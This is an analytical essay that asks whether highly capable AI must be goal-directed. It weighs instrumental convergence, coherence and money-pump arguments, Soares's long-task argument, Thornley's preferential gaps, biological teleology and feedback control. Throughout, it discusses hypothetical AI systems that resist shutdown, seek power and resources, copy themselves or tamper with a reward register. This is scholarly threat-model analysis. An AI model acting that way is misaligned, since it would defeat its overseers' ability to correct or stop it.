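# Does general capability imply goal-directedness? Evidence from teleology debates in biology

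## The argument from intelligence to resource-seeking, and what it means to have a goal

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a sufficiently capable system would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, whatever task its makers gave it. They reason that money, energy, computing power and time help with almost any aim, so a clever enough system with almost any aim has reason to seek them. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or conscious. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version at an AI conference in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it more carefully four years later. The general claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means is called instrumental convergence.

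The argument from "this system is very capable" to "this system will seek power" has four steps, though people often state it as one.

1. A very capable system is, or probably will be, goal-directed.
2. A goal-directed system is, or will become, a maximizer: it always picks the option with the highest expected value on one fixed scale.
3. A maximizer will value power and resources as means, more or less whatever it values for its own sake.
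4. A system that values power as a means will pursue it on a scale that is dangerous to people.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. A thermostat arguably has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't maximize anything, since it stops heating once the room is warm. Most people value money as a means to other ends but never rob a bank to get it.

Capability is how well a system performs across many kinds of task, whatever explains the performance. A system is goal-directed if its organization brings about a certain outcome despite disturbances. These definitions leave open whether capability implies goal-directedness. The classic statements of the argument tend to include an answer in their starting assumptions.

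### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's two theses

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) asked his audience to picture a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would resist being unplugged because it could not play chess once switched off. It would take resources because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it harms in getting them. To get from having goals to maximizing, Omohundro used a coherence argument, which holds that an agent whose preferences do not fit a single scale can be exploited.

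Omohundro assumed that the robot has a goal. He had already defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so his definition of intelligence included goal-directedness. His later, shorter version of the argument also starts from a goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) begins with the words "If your goal is to play good chess", and its advice to stay switched on follows only if the system has that goal.

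In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An AI could be very skilled at these and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, in the Philippines. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and Bostrom noted that giving a machine a particular goal could still be hard in practice.

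The prediction of resource-seeking comes from the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom named five things that would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better thinking, better technology, and resources. A modest goal does not reliably limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, could go on gathering resources after making the last one to keep checking that there really were 32. This example assumes a maximizer. An agent that stopped once it was sure enough would not behave this way, so the argument should state the step from goal-directed to maximizer separately. Bostrom also cautioned that agents with poor technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile.

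Both theses concern agents that already have final goals. Bostrom's only remark about what it takes to have a goal is that a set of motivations may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes" before the agent counts as having those motivations.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom listed power itself as a convergent goal, but others did later. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites several papers from 2021 onward that are sympathetic to the idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the resulting argument needs a strong form of instrumental convergence. It requires that agents pursue power and disempower humanity in the process, not just that power would be useful to many of them. Thorstad finds that no leading defence of the thesis establishes this.

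Defenders of the first step today often present it as likely rather than necessary. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the case she means to criticize, whose first premise is that any given superhuman system "is likely to be 'goal-directed'". She lists three reasons people give for this: goal-directed behaviour is worth money, training may produce it unintentionally, and coherence arguments may show that slightly goal-directed systems become more so. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that there will be strong incentives to build systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and he gives a rough probability for each of his premises.

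So a single very capable system with no goal would refute the claim that capability implies goal-directedness, but not Grace's premise or Carlsmith's. To weaken those premises, a critic would have to show that the usual routes to capability do not usually produce goals, or that the goals they produce are the wrong kind for the later steps of the argument.

### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

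One well-known objection is that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon are willing to grant each premise under its own reading of "intelligence". But the first premise concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill in pursuing a goal that somebody else has supplied. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

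Müller and Cannon doubt that the argument works if "intelligence" has the same sense throughout. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence with that kind of intelligence would be unable to. If the argument instead means instrumental intelligence throughout, chess programs that beat every human already have it, and they threaten nobody. Such a program optimizes play on a board of 64 squares and has no information about what the pieces look like, let alone about power stations. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and treat the electricity supply as relevant to winning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A dangerous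 chess machine would have to be like the general. But they ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a super-version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Defenders of the argument readily suppose that it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that it could work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They acknowledge that they may be wrong and that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

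Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could reflect on its goal. But to decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of "better", and while it is deciding, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach unless it changes its goal, and offers a guarded heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The Go machine can likewise consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility. It rejects the idea because it is false by the machine's own measure, much as a clever person rejects the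 idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

Häggström concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths and any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover them and act on them. He doubts that all of this holds but does not rule it out, and he admits "a bit of circularity" in assuming that stable final goals are possible. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also challenges his reply by disputing that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to take the means to any goal it has.

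Häggström seems right to reject the charge of equivocation, because a system can reflect on its goals while doing all of that reflecting in the service of one of them. But his reply covers only a system with a final goal in a very strong sense, a single standard that governs everything the system does, including its thinking about standards. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not simply move to a worthier goal, Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until something worthier turns up". The same kind of answer could be given whatever the machine did, so it does not help distinguish a system that has a goal from one that has none. Häggström even remarks in passing that it is open to debate whether humans, the most familiar example of general intelligence, have final goals.

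Defining intelligence in terms of goals doesn't help either. Müller and Cannon quote a widely used definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Anything intelligent in that sense has goals by definition, but we would still need to know what it means to have a goal to determine whether a system that does well on many tasks is intelligent in that sense.

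### Goals without minds

Biologists have long worked on this problem because they attribute goals to things that plainly do not think. A tadpole develops into a frog, a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, and the kidneys keep the water content of the blood steady. These processes seem directed at an end. An account of goals that covers them cannot depend on conscious intention, so it is worth trying on a machine whose inner life, if any, is unknown.

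Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is explanation by ends, goals or functions. A function is what a part or a behaviour is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Functions and goals often coincide, but not always. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the outcome it tracks can differ from the outcome that makes it useful. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day so as to keep the light around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright took constant light to be the goal of the movement and a steady oxygen supply to be its function. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but that would still be different from the goal.

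The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directedness of organisms, to distinguish it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Writers have since defined the word in several ways.

A purpose can also be either intrinsic, arising from the system itself, or extrinsic, coming from a maker or user. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) illustrates the difference with an oak, which grows, feeds and reproduces by nature, and a bed, which is for sleeping on only because of the people who make and use beds. The paper classes AI systems with the bed, since people impose the ends of maximizing reward or serving users from outside. That may well be right about where the ends come from, but it does not show that a machine will keep to them. In *Teleology*, a survey of the metaphysics of ends, Tugby recalls an observation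 by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two pioneers of feedback theory, that a complex weapon could turn out to persistently pursue targets its designer never intended.

Many biologists distrusted teleological language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026) lists four worries that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified. Teleological language may bring in a special life-force. It may also require backward causation. If a salmon swims in order to reach its stream, its future arrival appears to explain why it swims now. For both reasons, such language may conflict with mechanistic explanation. Finally, it may attribute the action of a mind where there is none. The entry also reports other authors' complaint that teleological claims cannot be tested.

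The worry about backward causation is the easiest to answer. Tugby notes that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation must concern what the knife is like now rather than a future event. The worry about minds is harder to answer, and it applies just as much to AI. Bostrom himself warned against anthropomorphizing, with the example of someone who complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate. Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that humans tend from a young age to see intention where there is none, and he takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) extends that doubt to AI agents and recommends that anyone who borrows the concept from biology also borrow its philosophical ambiguity. Biologists have not reached agreement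 either. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) reports that some of them reject talk of agency for every organism except humans, while others think agency is fundamental to all life.

### What an account must do, and six systems to try it on

The long dispute has produced a clear idea of how accounts of goals go wrong. Okasha names three failures in accounts that look only at outward behaviour, and any account of goals ought to avoid them.

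A definition of goal-directedness should exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns if nudged, but the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity explain everything it does. Some philosophers would accept the marble as goal-directed to a very small degree, and Tugby thinks this option is worth considering. But if marbles have goals, the step from capability to goal-directedness in the argument about AI becomes nearly trivial, and it lends almost no support to the steps after it.

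An account of what it means to have a goal should also identify which outcome is the goal. Omohundro's chess robot shows why this matters for machines. The robot will have some register that counts the games it has won. As long as it wins by playing, "win games" and "make the register go up" fit its behaviour equally well. If it could alter the register directly, it would keep playing chess only if its goal was to win games.

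An account of goal-directedness should allow for failure, including failure that was certain from the start. A salmon is still heading for its natal stream even if the stream has dried up, and a chemist can search for an element that does not exist. So an account cannot define the goal as whatever the behaviour ends up producing, since in these cases the behaviour never achieves the goal.

Six systems are useful for testing the accounts. The marble is included as a case that should not count as having a goal. A homing torpedo, which steers by the noise of a ship and corrects its course when the ship turns, is the standard example of a machine with a goal, though it can do only one thing. A bacterium swimming up a food gradient is alive but has no brain, and it is unclear whether its goal is the richer water, the food, or survival.

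A chess program plays better than any human but has no access to anything beyond the board. A language model is a network trained to predict text and then to give useful replies. When asked a single question, it may be able to write a proof, a poem or a legal brief, but it stops after answering, with little opportunity to meet an obstacle and get round it. A language-model agent on a long task, such as repairing a large piece of software, runs for hours, uses tools, reads error messages and tries something else when an attempt fails. The network inside the agent may be the same one that answered the single question. In that case, if the agent has a goal and the question-answerer has none, the difference must lie in the instructions, the tools and the loop that feeds results back in.

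## Why capability is expected to bring goals

The three reasons Grace lists for expecting capable systems to have goals would establish different things. The coherence argument, in its strongest form, is based on logic, so if it worked, a very capable system without goals would be impossible, or close to it. The argument from training supports only a tendency, which a different training method might avoid. The argument from usefulness is a prediction about what companies will choose, and they could choose otherwise or governments could require them to.

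### The money pump

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online explainer of the coherence argument, opens with a fair question: why would an AI care which theory of decision is popular with academics? The theory in question is expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome of an act a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent favours that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

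EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, P(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* in state *s*. An expected-utility maximizer ranks its options by this sum. For example, an act with a one-in-four chance of yielding 20 units of utility, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 5.

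Defenders of the coherence argument answer the question about popularity by arguing that other ways of choosing can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader a cent to swap it for C. It then pays a second cent to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again but is three cents poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds cost the agent three dollars. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranked A, B and C in a single order would have refused at least one of the swaps.

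In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that choose between lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. Such an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
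- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

The trader with the three swaps exploits a failure of transitivity. If similar schemes exploit failures of the other axioms, then only an expected-utility maximizer is safe from all of them. The argument continues that very advanced systems will not keep paying for nothing, and so will behave as expected-utility maximizers. Many writers go on to infer that these systems will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown. The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the machine works inside.

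### Why any behaviour passes the test

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is nearly empty. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his objection before answering it. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a poor example of a thing with a goal, but it perfectly maximizes some utility function. For each possible history of the world so far, the function assigns 1 unit to what the creature actually does next and 0 to anything else. Over 100 moments the creature gets 100 units, and any other behavior gets at most 99. The same method works for a rock or a chess program.

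It also means that the victim of the money pump may not be irrational. The agent may have wanted to hold A, then C, then B, then A again, rather than A as such, and thought three cents a fair price for the sequence. Grace points out that people often want sequences like this. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not tricked her.

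If coherence only means maximizing some utility function, every system is coherent, and we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it is coherent. If we call the twitching creature goal-directed too, then we have the same problem as with the marble in the bowl: goal-directedness is no sign of danger, because the creature isn't dangerous.

The agent has paid three cents for nothing only if we assume that it cares solely about what it holds at the end. If it can care about whole histories, it has made no mistake. The theorem holds for both kinds of preferences. Assuming that an AI cares about how things turn out therefore assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove. The axioms of independence and continuity concern gambles, so in a world without chance, an agent that could foresee everything would need only a consistent ranking to count as coherent, and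 that ranking could put sitting still at the top.

Shah's critics mostly agree with him on the logic. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The length of the utility function might provide a connection. The twitching creature's function has to list what the creature does after every possible history, so it is as long as a complete record of the behaviour and useless for predicting any of it. "Win the game" is short, and we can use it to predict a good deal about what a chess program will do in a new position. Length therefore seems a promising way to separate real goals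 from invented ones, but it relies on a short description fitting the chess program, which coherence does not guarantee.

### Pressure on a system that already has preferences

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but denies that this makes it useless for predicting behaviour. Shah's construction shows that coherence alone never reduces a behaviour's probability to zero, but coherence could still make some behaviours far more likely than others.

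She also objects that the construction is based only on behaviour, whereas coherence depends on what is going on inside. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but the quarrelling couple will probably settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

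An AI could be like the second car. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could explain this as a preference for that exact series of deals. But if the assistant actually has separate preferences for the user having a membership, for a better membership and for money, and weighs them differently each time, then it has a reason, by its own standards, to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival that wastes less money has an advantage over it.

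Grace guesses that changes like this lead toward goals, rather than toward more refined behavior without goals, because reform keeps most of what was there. For example, a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. Settling on a price also reduces waste. Similarly, a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans gets less done in any direction than a company that sticks with one.

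Grace is careful about how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and she mentions the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. A system with nothing like preferences may not face this pressure at all. Attempts to repair incoherent preferences can also fail. In her later list of counterarguments, Grace describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them the same. Its preferences still form a loop, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

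This version of the coherence argument starts from a system that already has loose, conflicting goals and explains why they might become more consistent. If it works, it supports the step from goal-directed to maximizer, but it doesn't apply to a capable system without preferences, so it gives no reason to expect capability to bring goals.

### Preferences with gaps

Even the step to maximizing is less well supported than the talk of theorems suggests. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or else pursue a dominated strategy, and found that none of them establishes it. A dominated strategy is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to maximization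 and is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. These arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave when the trader offers a deal. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so the case for all four axioms depends heavily on completeness.

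Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them is slightly improved. Someone who has no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, so this is not a gap. But someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such gaps still has to do something when it faces a choice, but it violates completeness and so does not maximize expected utility.

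The agent can keep a trader from exploiting the gap by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the trader offers the egg with the dollar, and the agent knows that if it declines, it will have to choose between the album and the egg alone. It might decline, since it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. Without the rule, it might then take the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to that either, and end up a dollar worse off than if it had accepted the first offer. Under the rule it takes the album, which its preferences already allowed.

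Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and think ahead. Suppose the rule forbids one of the remaining options because it is worse than something the agent declined, and the only alternative is worse still. Then both remaining options are worse than the one the agent declined, and an agent that thinks ahead would not have declined it. The agent does have to remember what it has declined, but this doesn't seem hard for an advanced AI.

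An agent of this sort could be extremely capable and have goals, but it would lack the single scale that the later steps of the argument about power rely on. Thornley therefore questions whether goals lead to maximizing, while Shah questions whether capability leads to goals.

Successful systems may also be open to exploitation. Company boards vote by majority. Suppose one director ranks three sites for a factory in the order X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. These preferences form the loop that the money pump needs, yet boards that vote this way run successful firms in very competitive markets. A loop does no harm until a trader knows about it and has the right things to sell, and most people who cheat a company find it easier to lie than to exploit a loop. Removing every loop also takes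 effort, which a designer might do better to spend on making the system good at its job.

### Long tasks and obstacles

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply to Shah by appealing to training instead of pure logic. Developers score AI systems on results during training. A strategy that goes round in circles scores badly, and so does one whose only goal is to produce its own sequence of twitches, so training eliminates both. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the scoring and no longer on the theorem.

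Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the argument from training in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). A system wants an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is the same as being goal-directed, and Soares makes no claim about what the system feels. He borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might well start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

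No one can plan every step of a large engineering project of a new kind in advance, because the world is too big and too full of surprises. A system won't finish if it gives up at the first surprise or switches to a new target after each one. To finish, it has to keep working out what went wrong, finding a way round, and turning back toward the same target. So Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for an AI to succeed at such projects without wanting anything. A chess program already has this ability on a small scale, since winning whatever the opponent does means steering the board into checkmate. In Soares's view, an investor who complains that AI can't yet run a long project alone and a worrier who is relieved that AI has no drives of its own have noticed the same fact.

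Soares adds that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but humans came to want other things, such as good meals and the company of friends, and later invented birth control, which lets them have fewer children. Soares expects something similar from AI. He also expects a system that has become very good at getting around obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

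When he wrote, AI systems did poorly at long projects. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so researchers can check whether agents with this ability also have goals.

As a claim about tasks, the argument is very nearly true by definition. A system that got past a month of obstacles and delivered working software was steering toward working software during that month. But this leaves open whether the system steers toward anything after the job is over, and where its goal came from. If the same network would pursue a very different goal just as persistently when given a different instruction, then training gave it a general skill at overcoming obstacles, and the goal comes with the task.

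Soares could answer that a system with a borrowed goal still has a goal while it works, and that a borrowed goal can be reason enough to resist interruption. That's fair, but whether the system resists will depend on which goal it has borrowed. A system can also pursue the goal "Finish this unless I tell you to stop" through any number of obstacles. In a review published beneath Soares's essay, a reader suggests that an AI could want both to complete a long project and to act with integrity, as people sometimes do, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. The reviewer considers this a possible solution in principle but expects plenty of difficulty in practice.

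Some kinds of competence also do not involve turning back toward a target. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, each of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could keep a house tidy. It does not search for ways to make the house tidy, so we should not expect it to find strange new ways to do so, or to manage in a house very unlike the one it was made for. It also has no tendency to become more coherent, unless one of its reflexes happens to alter the others. In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning at the time produced systems closer to this robot than to a maximizer.

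The robot shows that Soares's argument depends on a system meeting situations its designer didn't foresee. Stored responses may be enough for foreseen situations, but not for new ones. So the more a capability involves coping with surprises, the stronger the case for expecting goals along with it. The sort of capability that people worry about consists largely of coping with surprises. Answering even a very hard question may require much less of this than running a company does.

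### What people will pay for

The economic argument is that there is money in giving AI systems goals, because they can then replace more slow and expensive human work. A person with an objective would like to hand it over and have it done. Grace observes that an AI without goals could do almost the same intellectual labour, but somebody would have to work out what the objective requires and make the right requests one after another. A system with goals automates that work too. This argument does not depend on a theory of how minds work.

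It is unclear how much goal-directedness customers will want, which Grace describes as something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also operates the windows is further along. At the far end is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a full maximizer. Every existing goal-directed thing, including people, is a pseudo-agent by this definition, because none could carry out the calculations that full maximization requires. She adds that a single spectrum may be too simple, since two systems might weigh outcomes equally consistently while only one has any tendency to rebuild itself.

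Customers have reasons to avoid the most strongly goal-directed systems. If a maximizer does great damage whenever its goal differs slightly from its owner's, a milder version of the same fault will annoy owners long before it ruins anyone. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways no one foresaw. She expects the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what their users want without side effects that would put those users off. These systems would probably still have more agency than is best for everybody, since some of the side effects fall on other people. In the future she describes, an AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible plans and forecasts, but it does not invent a technology for manipulating everyone's brains, because nobody built it to behave that way.

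Grace also sketched a future in which buyers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, as the text and image generators of 2022 did, and companies had no trouble making AI without goals. Demand has instead shifted toward agents, and developers now compete to sell ones that work for hours without supervision. This is good evidence for the economic argument as a forecast, but weak evidence about whether the same companies could have built equally capable systems that were not agents.

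### Could capable systems without goals be built?

Whether anyone should try to build capable systems that lack goals depends on which of the three arguments is right. If logic tied goals to capability, the attempt would fail. If the tie comes from training on long tasks, developers could look for methods that reward something else, and they would need to watch for goals they didn't intend. If it comes only from demand, the obstacle is commercial, and laws or agreements between companies could in principle remove it. The argument from logic fails for the reason Shah gives, so nothing known about coherence rules out a capable system without goals. It is still unclear how strongly training pushes systems toward goals and how much people would give up to do without goal-directed systems.

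The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have argued since 2025 for trying to build what they call a Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act in the world to pursue any goal. They hope people could use it for research and to judge whether an action another AI proposes is likely to cause harm.

Soares's argument applies less strongly to a system that only answers questions than to an agent. Such a system meets few obstacles on the way to its answer, so there is less for a persistent target to explain. The argument still has some force, because to answer a hard enough scientific question, a system may have to decide what to find out first, allot its computing time and abandon lines of thought that lead nowhere. That looks like a long task with obstacles. It is unclear how much of this a system can do before it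 counts as pursuing something, and the success of a proposal of this kind depends on the answer.

People can also make a system that only answers questions part of an agent. A programmer can write a program that repeatedly queries the system for the action most likely to bring about some result, carries out that action and reports what happened. The resulting agent has a goal even if the system itself has none. A person who carries out the system's plans without understanding them plays much the same role as the program, only more slowly. So a developer who builds a capable system without goals has shown that such a system can exist, but has not ensured that other people won't make it part of an agent that has goals.

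Such a system may not be free of goals even to begin with. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts the network to reduce it. If having a goal only requires correcting errors until some target state is reached, then the training process has a goal, whether or not the finished network does.

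## Goals as feedback control

On the feedback account, a goal is the state toward which a system corrects its errors. The account grew out of work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied this idea to machines, animals and people in a short paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

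### Four divisions of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not what it is made of. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then subdivided behaviour in four successive steps.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone behaves passively. So does a soaring bird, because it steers with energy that stays in the air around it.

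Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands don't move toward a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful because seeking the target is part of how it works, although people built it and chose what it would seek.

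Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Broadly, feedback is any return of a system's output to its input, as when an amplifier adds part of its output to the incoming signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go past it, and they called only behaviour of this kind "teleological". A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but involves no feedback, because it is over before a signal from the eye could change it. The paper also suggests, somewhat inconsistently, that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. Presumably the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

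The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which requires predicting one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. This division is the closest the paper comes to a measure of capability, and it is separate from the test for purpose, which the amoeba and the cat both pass even though the cat is much better at catching what it pursues.

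### A regulator in numbers

A simple example of negative feedback is a thermostat that can both heat and cool a room. Suppose that once a minute it measures the temperature and corrects half of the error:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(20 − x(t))

Here x(t) is the temperature after t minutes, and 20 is the set point, or target temperature. The 0.5 is the gain, which sets how strongly the regulator responds to an error. If the room starts at 10 degrees, the error is 10, so the regulator adds 5 degrees and the room reaches 15. The next readings are 17.5 and 18.75. The regulator adds less each minute as the error shrinks, from 5 degrees to 2.5 to 1.25, and it never adds more than 10 degrees in total, however long it runs.

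Suppose someone opens a window and the room loses 1 degree a minute. Starting from 10 degrees, the temperature rises to 14, 16, 17 and 17.5, and eventually settles at 18. At 18 degrees the error is 2, so the regulator adds 1 degree a minute, as much as the room loses. It has to keep doing this while the window is open.

On the feedback account the goal is 20 degrees, because the heater responds to the distance from 20. An observer who watched only the temperature would probably say 18, because the room returns to 18 after every small disturbance. The observer could discover that the goal is 20 by opening the window wider. The room settles at 16 with a loss of 2 degrees a minute and at 14 with a loss of 3, which suggests that it would settle at 20 with no loss.

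Even this experiment does not prove that the set point is 20. A second device could have a set point of 19 and a small extra heater that always adds half a degree a minute. Its total output would be 0.5(19 − x) + 0.5, which equals 0.5(20 − x) at every temperature. The two devices would behave identically in any room, and we would have to open them to tell them apart.

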